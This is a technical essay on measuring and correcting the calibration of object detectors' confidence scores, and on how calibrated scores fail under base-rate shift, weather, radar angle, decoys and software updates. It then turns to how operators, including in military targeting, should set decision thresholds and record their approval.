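Errors in opposite directions cancel when they fall in the same bin, as they did for the detections in villages and on open ground. They can also cancel between classes. If 50 "truck" detections and 50 "bus" detections all score 0.80, and 45 of the trucks and 35 of the buses are correct, ECE is zero even though "truck" is right 90% of the time and "bus" only 70%. Testers can catch this by computing the error for each class separately, as LaECE does. But they have to suspect the right grouping, and the operator's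 software may not record the terrain or weather that would reveal it.

A low ordinary D-ECE can also hide errors that depend on box size. Küppers and colleagues corrected the scores of a detector called SSD using the scores alone, and the ordinary D-ECE afterwards was only 1.3%. When they also sorted the detections by width and height, the error was 10.7%, barely better than the 11.4% before the correction. A correction that took box size into account brought it down to 4.7%.

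Wider bins make cancellation more likely because they group more dissimilar detections together, while narrower bins hold fewer detections, so chance has more effect on the accuracy measured in each. Lane also notes that a tiny change in one score can move a detection into the next bin and make ECE jump. Some testers set the bin edges so that every bin holds the same number of detections, which avoids empty bins but can leave one very wide bin where scores are sparse.

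Confidence scores can have a perfect ECE without using any information from the image. In the table of 100 detections, 67 were correct, so scoring every detection 0.67 would bring ECE to zero, although the scores would be useless for ranking. Ferdous describes a similar problem in practice. When a vision-language model gives nearly the same confidence every time, its ECE mostly reflects whether that number happens to be close to the model's accuracy on the test, so Ferdous argues for also reporting how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

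### Discrimination and the Brier score

Testers often measure discrimination with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a correct detection scores higher than a wrong one (ties count as half). In the table it is 0.63, not far above the 0.5 for the detector that scores everything 0.67. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten would leave it at 0.63.

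The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, responds to both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared distance between each score and the outcome:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (score − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a detection's confidence score and its outcome, which is 1 if the detection is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. A correct detection scored 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum before averaging, while a wrong one with the same score adds 0.9025.

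For the table, the Brier score is 0.221. The detector that scores everything 0.67 also gets 0.221. To see why they tie, it helps to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's score and its share of correct detections, which is 0.011 here. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share correct and the overall share of 0.67, and it is also 0.011. Uncertainty, 0.221, depends only on the overall share of correct detections. The scores help distinguish correct detections from incorrect ones, but overconfidence raises the Brier score as much as this resolution lowers it. If the detector displayed 0.55, 0.70 and 0.80 instead, the miscalibration would disappear and the Brier score would fall to 0.210.

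The split works only when several detections share a score, so testers have to bin a real detector's scores first. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) shows the same pattern in a real detector. It reports that a correction cut D-ECE from 0.153 to 0.021 and the Brier score from 0.176 to 0.142, while the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the scores rank detections, stayed at 0.920.

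### How many labelled detections are enough

Every share in a reliability diagram is an estimate from a sample. If the true precision at some score is p and testers check n independent detections, the share they observe will usually (19 times out of 20) lie within this margin of p:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Testers need about 384 labelled detections at a given score level to estimate a precision of 0.90 to within 0.03. With only 30, the margin is about 0.11, so they could easily measure a true precision of 0.90 as 0.80 or 1.

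The 0.95 row of the table is based on 30 detections, 24 of them correct. If detections scored 0.95 were correct 95% of the time, 24 or fewer would be correct in only about one in 300 such samples, so the detector is almost certainly overconfident. The degree of overconfidence is much less clear, because the observed accuracy of 0.80 has a margin of error of 0.14. Thirty frames of the same parked truck would provide even less evidence, because they are not independent.

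Small samples also inflate ECE. A perfectly calibrated detector with the same three scores and the same numbers of detections would show an ECE of about 0.05 on average, because ECE counts random gaps in either direction as errors. Lane notes that ECE shrinks as the dataset grows, even when the detector stays the same. A supplier who measures an ECE of 0.03 on 50,000 detections and a customer who measures 0.06 on 200 may therefore be seeing the same performance.

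Rare objects require far more labelled data. Suppose testers have labelled 10,000 detections, 1% of them are labelled "rocket launcher", and those are spread evenly over ten score levels. That leaves ten of these detections at each level and a margin of about 0.19 around a precision of 0.90. Getting 384 at each level would take 384,000 labelled detections. Testers can seek out more images of launchers, but then launchers are more common in the test than in the field, which changes the precision. They can also pool launchers with trucks and report one figure for "vehicle", but then errors on launchers hardly affect the result.

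Scores for rare objects may not behave like scores for common ones. Soon and Hsieh measured the correlation between an object's size and its score on LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 categories. It was 0.49 for rare categories and 0.39 for frequent ones, so small size distorts the scores of rare objects more. Operators probably have the least evidence about what a score means when the label is most important, as with "rocket launcher, 0.90".

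The labels can be wrong too, as the title of *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) suggests. If three of the six detections counted as wrong in the 0.95 row were real vehicles that the human labeller had overlooked, that row's precision would be 0.90 instead of 0.80. Adding more detections checked by the same careless labeller would not fix this error.

### Correcting the scores

Once testers know how scores relate to outcomes, they can convert each score into one that matches outcomes more closely, without retraining the detector. This is called post-hoc calibration, or recalibration. There are three common methods.

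Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one fitted number, the temperature. For the earlier region that scored 0.84 as a truck, a temperature of 2 turns the logits of 4, 2 and 1 into 2, 1 and 0.5, and the scores for truck, bus and car become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The ranking stays the same, but the truck score is lower. Testers choose the temperature that minimizes a penalty on a set of labelled detections, usually the same logarithmic penalty used to train the network.

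Platt scaling adds a shift. It turns the score s back into a logit, multiplies this by a number a, adds a number b, and applies the sigmoid again:

corrected score = sigmoid(a × log(s / (1 − s)) + b)

Fitting this to the 100 detections gives a ≈ 0.47 and b ≈ 0.06. The scores 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 become 0.56, 0.67 and 0.81. These are close to the observed shares of 0.55, 0.70 and 0.80, but not exact, because a curve with only two adjustable parameters can't pass through all three of these points.

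Isotonic regression assumes only that the curve never falls. In the table, the shares already rise with the score, so the method replaces the scores with 0.55, 0.70 and 0.80. If only 15 of the 30 detections scored 0.80 had been correct, their share would be 0.50, lower than the 0.55 of the group below. The method would then pool the two groups and give both the score 37 ÷ 70, or 0.53. This flexibility helps when there is plenty of data, but with little data the method fits random variation in the sample.

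All three methods need labelled data, so someone who can see the images has to fit the correction and then test it on detections that were not used to fit it. Isotonic regression gives the 100 detections an ECE of zero, but only because it was fitted to the labels of those same detections. Küppers and colleagues fitted their corrections on 70% of a set of images, tested them on the other 30%, and repeated this with 20 random splits. The D-ECE of one detector, Faster R-CNN, fell from 19.2% to 1.3% with a version of Platt scaling and to 0.9% with histogram binning, an even simpler method that replaces each score with the precision of its bin.

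The data used to fit a correction must also resemble the images the detector will later process. Kuzucu and colleagues corrected a detector called D-DETR and tested it on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Isotonic regression fitted on other COCO images cut the detector's calibration error (D-ECE) from 12.8% to 1.3%. When the same method was fitted on a different collection, Objects365, the error was 14.2%, which is worse than with no correction. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that recalibrating for new conditions is difficult without labels from those conditions.

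When a detector searches for a typed phrase, changing the phrase can make a calibration correction inaccurate. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), a study of plant images, notes that the same object may score 0.78 with one prompt and 0.15 with another. A correction curve fitted to scores from the first prompt would be badly wrong for scores from the second.

Even a good correction cannot recover objects the detector missed. In tests by Conde and colleagues, histogram binning improved D-ECE but did not improve any of the three measures that count misses. Running the detector on flipped and resized copies of each image, which can find more objects, improved those three measures slightly.

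Correction can also change which detections pass a cut-off that an operator already uses. After isotonic regression, no detection in the example scores above 0.80. An operator told to look at everything above 0.90 would see an empty map, even though the detector has found the same vehicles. Whoever installs the correction has to reset such cut-offs.

Some researchers instead build calibration into training by adding a penalty for scores that don't match outcomes. Kuzucu and colleagues found this less effective than rescaling scores after training. Cal-DETR, a version of D-DETR trained with such a penalty, had a D-ECE of 8.7%, while ordinary D-DETR with Platt scaling had 0.9%. On street scenes, just training D-DETR for longer and on larger images cut its error from 13.8% to 2.9%, while Cal-DETR trained the same way had 4.0%. *Correctness Metric Matters* accepts that training-time methods are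 now worthwhile only if they fix something that rescaling cannot, such as a bad rule for which tiny boxes count as correct.

### Results for detectors

Detectors can also be underconfident. Soon and Hsieh examined 56,630 detections from COCO with scores of at least 0.05 and found that the scores were too low for objects of every size. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.102 for small objects, 0.079 for medium ones and 0.110 for large ones. An operator who treated a score of 0.3 from such a detector as a 30% chance would dismiss many real objects.

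Another correction needs no labels. On a logarithmic scale, the scores of small and medium objects vary more than those of large ones. The correction reduces that spread to match the spread for large objects, which also raises the scores, for example from 0.18 to about 0.26 for a small object. The ECE fell to 0.047 for small objects and 0.040 for medium ones. The method cannot check whether the scores of large objects are right, and their ECE stayed at 0.110. It also moved more false detections up the ranking, so average precision, which measures how well scores rank detections, fell from 0.500 to 0.476.

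Kuzucu and colleagues provide the widest comparison. They tested 14 detectors on COCO before and after correction, fitting a separate curve for each class on images that they kept apart from the test. The errors below are LaECE₀ percentages for five of the detectors, so they measure agreement between score and overlap:

| Detector | Uncorrected | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
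| UP-DETR | 34.4 | 10.0 | 8.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 27.0 | 10.4 | 8.6 |
| EVA | 17.4 | 8.6 | 7.1 |
| GroundingDINO | 13.8 | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| Co-DETR | 10.8 | 8.6 | 6.7 |

Before correction, the same confidence score meant very different chances of a correct detection, depending on the detector. EVA and Co-DETR were about equally accurate, but EVA's calibration error was much larger, so a buyer could not have judged from accuracy which scores to trust. After isotonic regression, all 14 detectors had calibration errors between 6.7% and 8.9%. A supplier with suitable labelled images therefore has little reason to ship uncorrected scores.

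Those averages still hide errors in the scores of individual detections. After correction, Co-DETR found 77.3% of the objects with a precision of 89.9%, and its boxes overlapped the true ones by 81.2% on average. But the score of a typical detection differed from its actual overlap by 19.3 percentage points. The 6.7% in the table is smaller because it compares averages over groups of detections, where scores that are too high offset scores that are too low.

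Calibration was worse for rare categories. On LVIS, which includes many of them, three detectors had calibration errors of 25% to 26% before isotonic regression and about 17% after it, roughly twice the corrected error on COCO. All of these tests used photographs similar to those used to fit the corrections, and none used radar or military imagery.

### Results for vision-language models

Most calibration tests of vision-language models check answers to questions about images, not bounding boxes. *VL-Calibration*, which asks for separate confidences in perception and reasoning, cut the ECE of Qwen3-VL models from 0.421 to 0.098 across thirteen such tests. With an ECE of 0.421, a model that always claimed 90% confidence would be right about half the time.

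A lower ECE after training does not show that a model's confidence depends more on the image. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL models of two sizes, measuring how well their stated confidence tracked their account of the image, their reasoning and their answer. *VL-Calibration* lowered ECE but did not strengthen this connection, which was weakest for the account of the image. A model can improve its ECE by learning how often it tends to be right on a certain kind of question, much like the detector that scores everything 0.67. An operator who cannot open the image needs a confidence score that drops when that particular image is unclear, and a low ECE does not establish that the score will do so.

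Most of the available evidence on box scores concerns ranking. *DetPO* (2026) tested ways to score the boxes from a Qwen3-VL model, which otherwise come without scores. Asking the model for a confidence gave a better ranking than scoring every box 1.0, and a score computed from the model's logits did better still. Scores from a separate model that compares image crops with class names made the ranking worse. These results concern only the order of the boxes, so a developer who adopted the best method would still have to collect labelled detections and check how often boxes scored 0.95 are correct.

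## Why a score that passed its tests can fail in use

A calibration test measures how often detections with a given score are correct in one collection of images. If the detector is later used in another region or season, or with another sensor, detections scored 0.90 can be correct more or less often than they were in the test. This can happen even if the detector and the objects stay the same, because real objects may make up a different share of what the detector scores.

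### When real objects are rarer than in the test

In an invented example, testers run a detector on 10,000 candidate places, half of which contain a vehicle. The detector gives a score of 0.90 to 900 of the 5,000 vehicles and to 100 of the 5,000 other places. Of the 1,000 detections with that score, 900 are correct, so the score is calibrated.

An operator then uses the detector in a region where only one candidate in a hundred is a vehicle, so 10,000 candidates include 100 vehicles and 9,900 other places. As in the test, 18% of the vehicles and 2% of the other places score 0.90, which gives 18 correct detections and 198 false ones. Only about 8% of the 216 detections are correct.

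The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in odds:

odds that a detection scored s is real = [P(s | real) / P(s | not real)] × prior odds

The prior odds are the base rate written as odds, so a base rate of one in a hundred is 1 to 99. The fraction in brackets is how much more often real objects get the score s than other things do. Here it is 18% divided by 2%, or 9, in both regions. Dividing the equation for the new region by the equation for the old one therefore cancels the fraction:

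new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. The prior odds fall from 1 to 1/99, so the new odds are 9/99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of 1 in 12. The same calculation for other scores gives:

| Score, calibrated where 1 in 2 is real | Chance where 1 in 10 is real | Chance where 1 in 100 is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 8% |
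| 0.99 | 92% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% |

A score can also be too low. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a disease outbreak, when a classifier's results should change because more people are ill. If a detector's scores are calibrated where one candidate in a hundred is real, but the detector is used where half are real, a candidate scored 0.30 has about a 98% chance of being real. An operator who ignored such candidates would miss vehicles.

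Base rates in the data often differ from those in use because of how someone assembled the data. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) notes that over-representing a rare class in training data causes this shift even more often than a real change in frequency does. Testers cause the same shift when they add extra images of rocket launchers. A better detector would still need its scores corrected for the shift, since *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible classifier does.

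The formula assumes that each kind of object looks the same in both places, which *Shift Happens* (2021) gives as the definition of a prior probability shift. The assumption covers false candidates as well as vehicles. When a detector is moved from farmland to a city, the false candidates are market stalls and rooftop tanks instead of hay bales. These may score 0.90 more or less often than hay bales did, which would make the 8% only a rough guide.

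Small calibration errors can also grow when the base rate changes. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error stays the same size in log odds but may become larger or smaller as a probability. If detections scored 0.90 were actually correct 95% of the time in the test, the corrected probability should be 16%, twice the 8% that the formula gives for 0.90.

Software can estimate the new base rate without labels. It starts with a guess, corrects every score with the formula, uses the average corrected score as its next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing much. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, found this approach very effective, provided the scores are calibrated first. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) likewise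 says that overconfident scores need calibrating before such a correction. The method also needs the scores of all candidates, but an operator normally receives only those above the threshold.

### When the images look different

Fog, snow, a new camera, a steeper viewing angle or heavier image compression can all change how a vehicle looks in an image, and no formula can predict the effect on its score from the old test. Someone has to measure the effect, but *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) notes that most researchers long tested calibration methods only on data from the same source as the data used to fit them.

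For satellite and aerial images, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 pretrained networks, each with a small classifier on top that gave every image one label. They added artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels of severity. The average accuracy was:

| Corruption | Clean images | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 84% | 34% | 15% |
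| Sensor noise | 84% | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 66% | 47% |

Confidence fell much less than accuracy. On clean images, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.04. With the heaviest cloud, ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, almost always because the models were overconfident. An overconfident model with 15% accuracy and an ECE of 0.70 has an average confidence of 85%. Blur did less harm, and 13 of the 16 networks still had an ECE below 0.2 at severity 3.

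The models' calibration ranking on clean images had almost no relation to their ranking under moderate cloud, so a buyer could not have picked the safest model from tests on clean images. Networks trained on satellite images became more overconfident under every corruption than networks trained on everyday photographs. Lehmann and colleagues hypothesize that the satellite-trained networks' internal features change too little when the image degrades, so the classifier's confidence does not fall. They also audited 152 papers on such satellite models and found that none reported a calibration measure.

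Recalibration on clean images did not help under cloud. After temperature scaling, the satellite-trained networks still had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.40 at severity 3. Replacing the classifier with a Gaussian process, a more conservative statistical model, roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. The tests used artificial corruptions and whole-image labels, so the figures may not carry over to a detector in real weather.

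Two detectors for self-driving cars fared better. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, tested one that uses cameras and one that uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. They corrected the scores by isotonic regression on clean data, then added ten kinds of corruption to the sensor data. The table gives the detection calibration error (D-ECE):

| Data | Camera, uncorrected | Camera, corrected | Lidar, uncorrected | Lidar, corrected |
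|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8.6% | 3.0% | 15.5% | 1.9% |
| Corrupted | 13.0% | 7.4% | 22.5% | 7.1% |

The old correction still removed much of the error, but the remaining error was about 2.5 times as large as on clean data for the camera and nearly four times as large for lidar. The correction probably helped here because these detectors were already poorly calibrated on clean data, and part of that error persisted under corruption. The satellite classifiers were already almost calibrated, so temperature scaling had little to correct.

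Beemelmanns and colleagues also built a correction that adjusts a score according to how closely the detector's internal features resemble those of correctly detected training objects. Under corruption it improved the results only slightly, to 7.2% and 6.9%. It helped more with a camera detector that they trained in Boston and tested in Singapore. The error in that test was 10.1% without correction, 5.1% with isotonic regression and 3.6% with the new method.

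A small amount of local data can recalibrate a detector better than a large amount of the original data. *Can We Trust You?* (Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2019) tested a lidar detector on a dataset with different places, weather and sensors. Its calibration error, averaged over class scores and box measurements, was 0.22. Isotonic regression reduced the error to 0.12 when fitted on the original data, and to 0.03 when fitted on 1% of the new data. Someone still has to label that 1%, which may be impossible in a war zone.

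Calibration can improve or worsen when the data changes. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that it improved on one shifted dataset, where objects were 50% bigger and each image held fewer of them, but worsened on a harder set of traffic scenes. Within a single new region, it can also improve for some detections and worsen for others, since *Generalization Under Scrutiny* notes that the error can vary by class, size and location. The detectors that Soon and Hsieh studied gave small objects lower scores, so altitude alone might change their scores, because every vehicle looks smaller as a drone climbs.

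A detector can also have well-calibrated scores in bad weather and still detect objects poorly. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares two earlier studies. In one, a detector on unfamiliar street scenes mostly erred by missing objects. In the other, recalibration improved the scores in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately. Both studies set their thresholds once, on familiar data, so neither could guarantee how many objects the detector would miss in the new conditions.

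### Radar images and the ground around a vehicle

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured how well a network identifies vehicles in radar images. The study recorded only the network's labels, so it shows how often the network is wrong in new conditions but not how confident the network is.

The network identified 40 types of civilian vehicle with 96.8% accuracy in the two kinds of terrain used for training, but with 22.8% accuracy in three others. Accuracy fell partly because the network relied on the surroundings, which differed between vehicle types in the training terrain. When Shaya blanked out the vehicles, the network still identified 75.6% of them correctly in that terrain. In the new terrain, blanking out everything except the vehicle raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%.

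Accuracy also depended on the angle at which the radar looked down. With the amount of training data held constant, networks trained on images from a single angle were 83% to 89% accurate at that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Because the angle of each image is always known, Shaya proposes that software send a detection to an analyst whenever the image's angle is far from the nearest training angle.

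### Objects the detector never learned

A classifier gives an answer for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) explains that training fits a continuous function to examples, and that the function still gives an output in regions with no examples.

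A detector can give a very high score to an object unlike any in its training data. Suppose a toy detector separates trucks from cars by length alone, with a logit of 2 × (length in metres − 6). A 4-metre car gets a logit of −4, which the sigmoid turns into a truck score of 0.02. An 8-metre truck gets a logit of 4 and a score of 0.98. A 12-metre shed gets a logit of 12, which a screen would show as 1.00. The shed scores higher than the truck because it is further from the 6-metre dividing line, and training did not correct this because the data included no sheds. Real networks combine thousands of features, but an unfamiliar object can still fall far on the "truck" side of the dividing line and get a high score.

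More often, detectors seem to overlook unfamiliar objects. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on objects outside their list of classes, along with methods for flagging such objects as unknown. On average, the detectors missed most of the unknown objects. They found more of those that resembled a known class, such as a fox for a detector trained to detect dogs, but were also more likely to mislabel them. The flagging methods identified about 14% of these lookalikes as unknown, and between 3% and 9% of the objects least like the known classes.

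A gap in the training data can lead a network to misidentify objects in radar images. In one of Shaya's experiments, 30 vehicle types had training images taken at a steep angle, while ten had only shallow-angle images. The network correctly identified just 9.0% of the steep-angle images of those ten types and mistook 89.5% for one of the other 30. Accuracy was higher, at 22.4%, when none of the 40 types had steep-angle training images. The first network had apparently learned to treat the steep angle itself as a sign of the 30 types.

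Methods for flagging unfamiliar objects have improved. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) gives SAM 3 the detector's label as a search phrase. If the detector reports a cow and SAM 3 finds no cow there, the software flags the detection as unfamiliar. When the flag was set so that 95% of known objects passed, 5% to 17% of unfamiliar objects also passed, depending on the dataset. The best earlier method of this kind let through 19% to 26%.

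The check passed 22% of small unfamiliar objects and 4% of large ones, which is a drawback for aerial images. The test counted only unfamiliar objects that the detector had boxed, and the detector boxed nothing in 37% to 76% of the frames. Montoya and colleagues criticise this kind of test for ignoring objects the detector misses. The check also needs the image, so only someone with access to the image can run it, though they could send the result along with the score.

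Base rates affect these flags too. If one detection in a hundred is unfamiliar, and the software flags 95% of unfamiliar detections and 5% of familiar ones, about 16% of its flags will be right. An operator who sees mostly false flags may stop paying attention to any of them.

An opponent can create unfamiliar images on purpose. Camouflage tends to lower the scores of real vehicles, while decoys give high scores to things that are not vehicles. Suppose nine of every ten detections scored 0.90 are real, and then an opponent puts out three decoys for each vehicle that also score 0.90. Only nine of every 37 detections with that score are now real, or about 24%. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that some models still reported deliberately altered objects, but as something else or in the wrong place.

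### Updates that leave the screen unchanged

Most deployed models stop learning once training ends, as Stadelmann and colleagues note, so a detector doesn't adapt to winter by itself. Its behaviour changes when someone installs a new version, and a more accurate version can have worse calibration. As Feng and colleagues continued to train their detector, its position estimates became more accurate, but after the 65th pass through the training data the calibration error of those estimates tended to rise.

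Suppose detections scored 0.90 by the old version were correct 75% of the time, and operators learned from experience to discount them. If the new version is correct 92% of the time at 0.90, the same operators will dismiss good detections, because the marker looks the same as before. If an update instead makes detections at a given score less likely to be correct, operators who had learned to trust that score will act on bad detections for the same reason.

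Changes outside the detector can have the same effect. A supplier might compress images more heavily to save bandwidth, or alter a threshold inside the software. Suppose a vehicle scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 in three video frames, and the display shows the average, 0.73. If an update discards frames that score below 0.5, the display shows 0.90 for the same vehicle in the same video. Raising the cut-off on the final display is less of a problem, because it only hides weaker markers and doesn't change what the remaining ones mean.

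### The highest scores out of millions

An operator rarely sees a random sample of detections. Software may search millions of places and show only the hundred detections with the highest scores. This does no harm if each score is calibrated for that search, because 90% of the detections scored 0.90 will then be correct. But scores that are right only on average can be too high at the top. For example, if 300 detections each have an 80% chance of being correct, and noise gives a hundred of them a score of 0.70, a hundred 0.80 and a hundred 0.90, the average score is right, but the hundred scored 0.90 still have only an 80% chance each of being correct.

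Confidence scores can be close to accuracy on average but much too high for the labels with the highest scores. *Artificially Intelligent Vision Systems are Overconfident, Like Humans* reports a test of four commercial image-recognition systems, from Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon and Google. The systems labelled 1,208 photographs that 100 people had taken of objects in and around their homes and that had never been online. Over all labels, average confidence was 46% and accuracy was 44%. Among labels with at least 80% confidence, average confidence was 90% but accuracy was only 63%. Accuracy meant how many people would agree with a label, as estimated by human judges, so a true but unusual label may have counted as partly wrong.

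Large searches also turn up mistakes too rare to have appeared in testing. Suppose that one place in 100,000 has a shed roof that the detector can't distinguish from a truck. A test on 5,000 places has about a 95% chance of containing no such roof, so the detector would probably pass. A search of 10 million places would find about a hundred of them, all with very high scores, and they could fill much of the operator's list.

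### What the operator can notice

In most of these cases a single score gives no sign of the problem. Lehmann and colleagues tested whether low confidence could serve as a warning by removing the least confident 10% of answers. On clean images the remaining answers were more accurate, but as the corruption grew more severe the gain shrank to nothing, because many of the wrong answers were confident. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* also found that the detectors' outputs did not reveal the shift. A stream of markers over days or weeks may offer some clues, and access to the images usually offers more:

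| What went wrong | With scores and markers only | With the images as well |
|---|---|---|
| Real objects are rare | Perhaps more markers than seems plausible | Most of the markers checked are wrong |
| Cloud, fog or blur | Perhaps fewer markers, which could also mean fewer vehicles | The image is visibly poor |
| New terrain or radar angle | Usually nothing | Different surroundings, though their effect on the score is unclear |
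| Unfamiliar object | An ordinary label and score, or no marker | Often the object itself, if it is large enough to recognise |
| Decoy | An ordinary label and score | Perhaps nothing, if the decoy also fools people |
| New software version | Perhaps a sudden jump in typical scores | The same jump, and a chance to compare old and new results |
| Selection of top scores | Usually nothing | The same mistake again and again, such as one type of roof |

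Even with the images, an operator would have to check dozens of markers to find out that 0.90 now means 8%.

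## What an operator can add without seeing the data

An operator who knows exactly how often detections with a given score are correct must still decide whether that is often enough to act. That depends on how much acting would help if the detection is right and how much harm it would do if the detection is wrong.

### How high the probability has to be

Let B be the benefit of acting on a correct detection and C the cost of acting on a wrong one, both compared with doing nothing. If the detection has a probability p of being correct, acting gains on average

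p × B − (1 − p) × C

which is above zero when

p > C / (B + C)

If a wrong action does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good (B = 1, C = 19), the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. The operator should then not act on "vehicle, 0.87", although the object is probably a vehicle. If the action is instead to send a drone for a second look, and finding a vehicle gains 4 while a wasted flight loses 1, the threshold is 0.20 and 0.87 is high enough. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general rule and notes that a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

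The rule also works backwards, from a threshold to the values behind it. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. That means he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Likewise, a commander who allows strikes at 0.80 has implicitly judged that a wrong strike does only four times as much harm as a right one does good.

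Elkan warns against measuring costs and benefits from different starting points. A planner might count a destroyed launcher as a benefit of 1 and the same launcher left alone as a cost of 1. This counts the same gain twice and lowers the threshold from 0.95 to about 0.90. The formula also assumes that acting on a correct detection does some good, which may be false even when the label is correct.

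### What approval adds when the operator has only the score

An operator who knows only an object's score can do no better than follow a fixed rule, which software could apply. For any given score, either acting or not acting is better on average, so the best rule makes that choice every time the score appears. If the scores are calibrated, this rule is a simple threshold, as *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) points out. If they are not, the rule may have a different cut-off or skip a range of scores.

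Departing from the rule doesn't help. Suppose a calibrated detector scores 1,000 detections 0.87, and the operator approves 600 of them on instinct, with nothing else to go on. About 522 of those will be correct, which is still 87%. In symbols,

P(correct | score, approved) = P(correct | score)

A second operator looking at the same screen could not confirm the detection either. The marker's label and position don't help unless the operator knows something about the place that the software does not. A report that "a human confirmed the vehicle" would therefore mislead its readers.

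Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that when people have no information beyond what the model has, the best decisions should come from automation, though an organisation may still keep a human involved for liability reasons.

An operator's approval can still be useful even if it doesn't help identify the object. It makes a named person responsible, and that person can refuse to use a detector that has no test record. The delay also allows time for a new report to arrive or a commander to call off the action, though the vehicle may drive away in the meantime.

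The operator can also veto an action on other grounds, such as a ceasefire or a clinic beside the road. A nearby clinic makes a mistake more harmful. If it raises C, the measure of that harm, from 19 to 99, the threshold rises from 0.95 to 0.99, and a score of 0.97 is no longer enough. Knowing about the clinic improves the operator's decision but doesn't show whether the object is a vehicle. A record of approval should therefore use wording such as "no objection to acting" instead of "vehicle confirmed".

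### The price of a wrong score

The average gain from acting can also be written as p × (B + C) − C, so an error in p changes the result by that error times B + C. With B = 1 and C = 19, an operator who acts on a score of 0.95 expects to break even. If such detections are correct only 80% of the time, 100 actions bring 80 gains of 1 and 20 losses of 19, for a total loss of 300. The average loss is 3 per action, which is the error of 0.15 times 20.

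The same error does no harm to the decision about the drone. With B = 4 and C = 1, the average gain from a flight falls from 3.75 to 3.00, but flying is still the right choice. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a way to measure miscalibration as the payoff people lose by trusting the predictions. Hullman and colleagues note that expected calibration error (ECE) is a loose upper limit on that loss. An operator can therefore infer little from a supplier's ECE about how much they could lose until someone specifies the action.

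Scores that are too low can also lead to bad decisions. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) describes predictions of 0.4 and 0.6 for events that happen 20% and 80% of the time. With a threshold of 0.70 (B = 3, C = 7), an operator who trusted these scores would never act, and would miss an average gain of 1 per detection scored 0.6.

Operators often suspect that the scores are off but don't know in which direction. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) points out that overestimates and underestimates can have different consequences, which makes it hard to decide how far to move the threshold. Suppose detections scored 0.95 are equally likely to be correct 80% of the time or 100% of the time. With B = 1 and C = 19, acting loses 3 in the first case and gains 1 in the second, an average loss of 1. Near the top of the scale, a score can be much too high but only slightly too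 low, which is a reason for caution when mistakes do serious harm.

### Adding independent knowledge

An operator who knows something that the detector does not can improve on the score. Suppose the marker reads "rocket launcher, 0.95", and the operator has a list of friendly positions that the software doesn't use. The list shows friendly engineering trucks at that spot. Bayes' rule combines the two:

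new odds = odds from the score × [P(report | launcher) / P(report | not a launcher)]

Suppose the list shows friendly trucks beside 2% of the real launchers with this score and 20% of the false detections, because the detector tends to mistake those trucks for launchers. If the list shows a truck beside this detection, the fraction is 2% divided by 20%, or 0.1. The odds fall from 19 to 1 to 1.9 to 1, a probability of 0.66, and the operator should not fire. If the list shows nothing there, the fraction is 98% divided by 80%, and the probability rises only from 0.95 to 0.96. The list is therefore much more useful for stopping an action than for justifying one. An operator who knows that launchers are rarer here than in the test can also apply the base-rate correction.

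The calculation goes wrong if the software has already used the same evidence. Suppose the image alone gave odds of 2 to 1, and the software multiplied them by 10 because of an intercepted radio signal. The odds are now 20 to 1, which the screen shows as 0.95. An operator who has read the same intercept and multiplies by 10 again gets 200 to 1, or 0.995. Among 1,000 such markers, the operator would expect about 5 to be wrong, when about 48 would be. To avoid this mistake, the operator needs to know which sources the software used for the marker.

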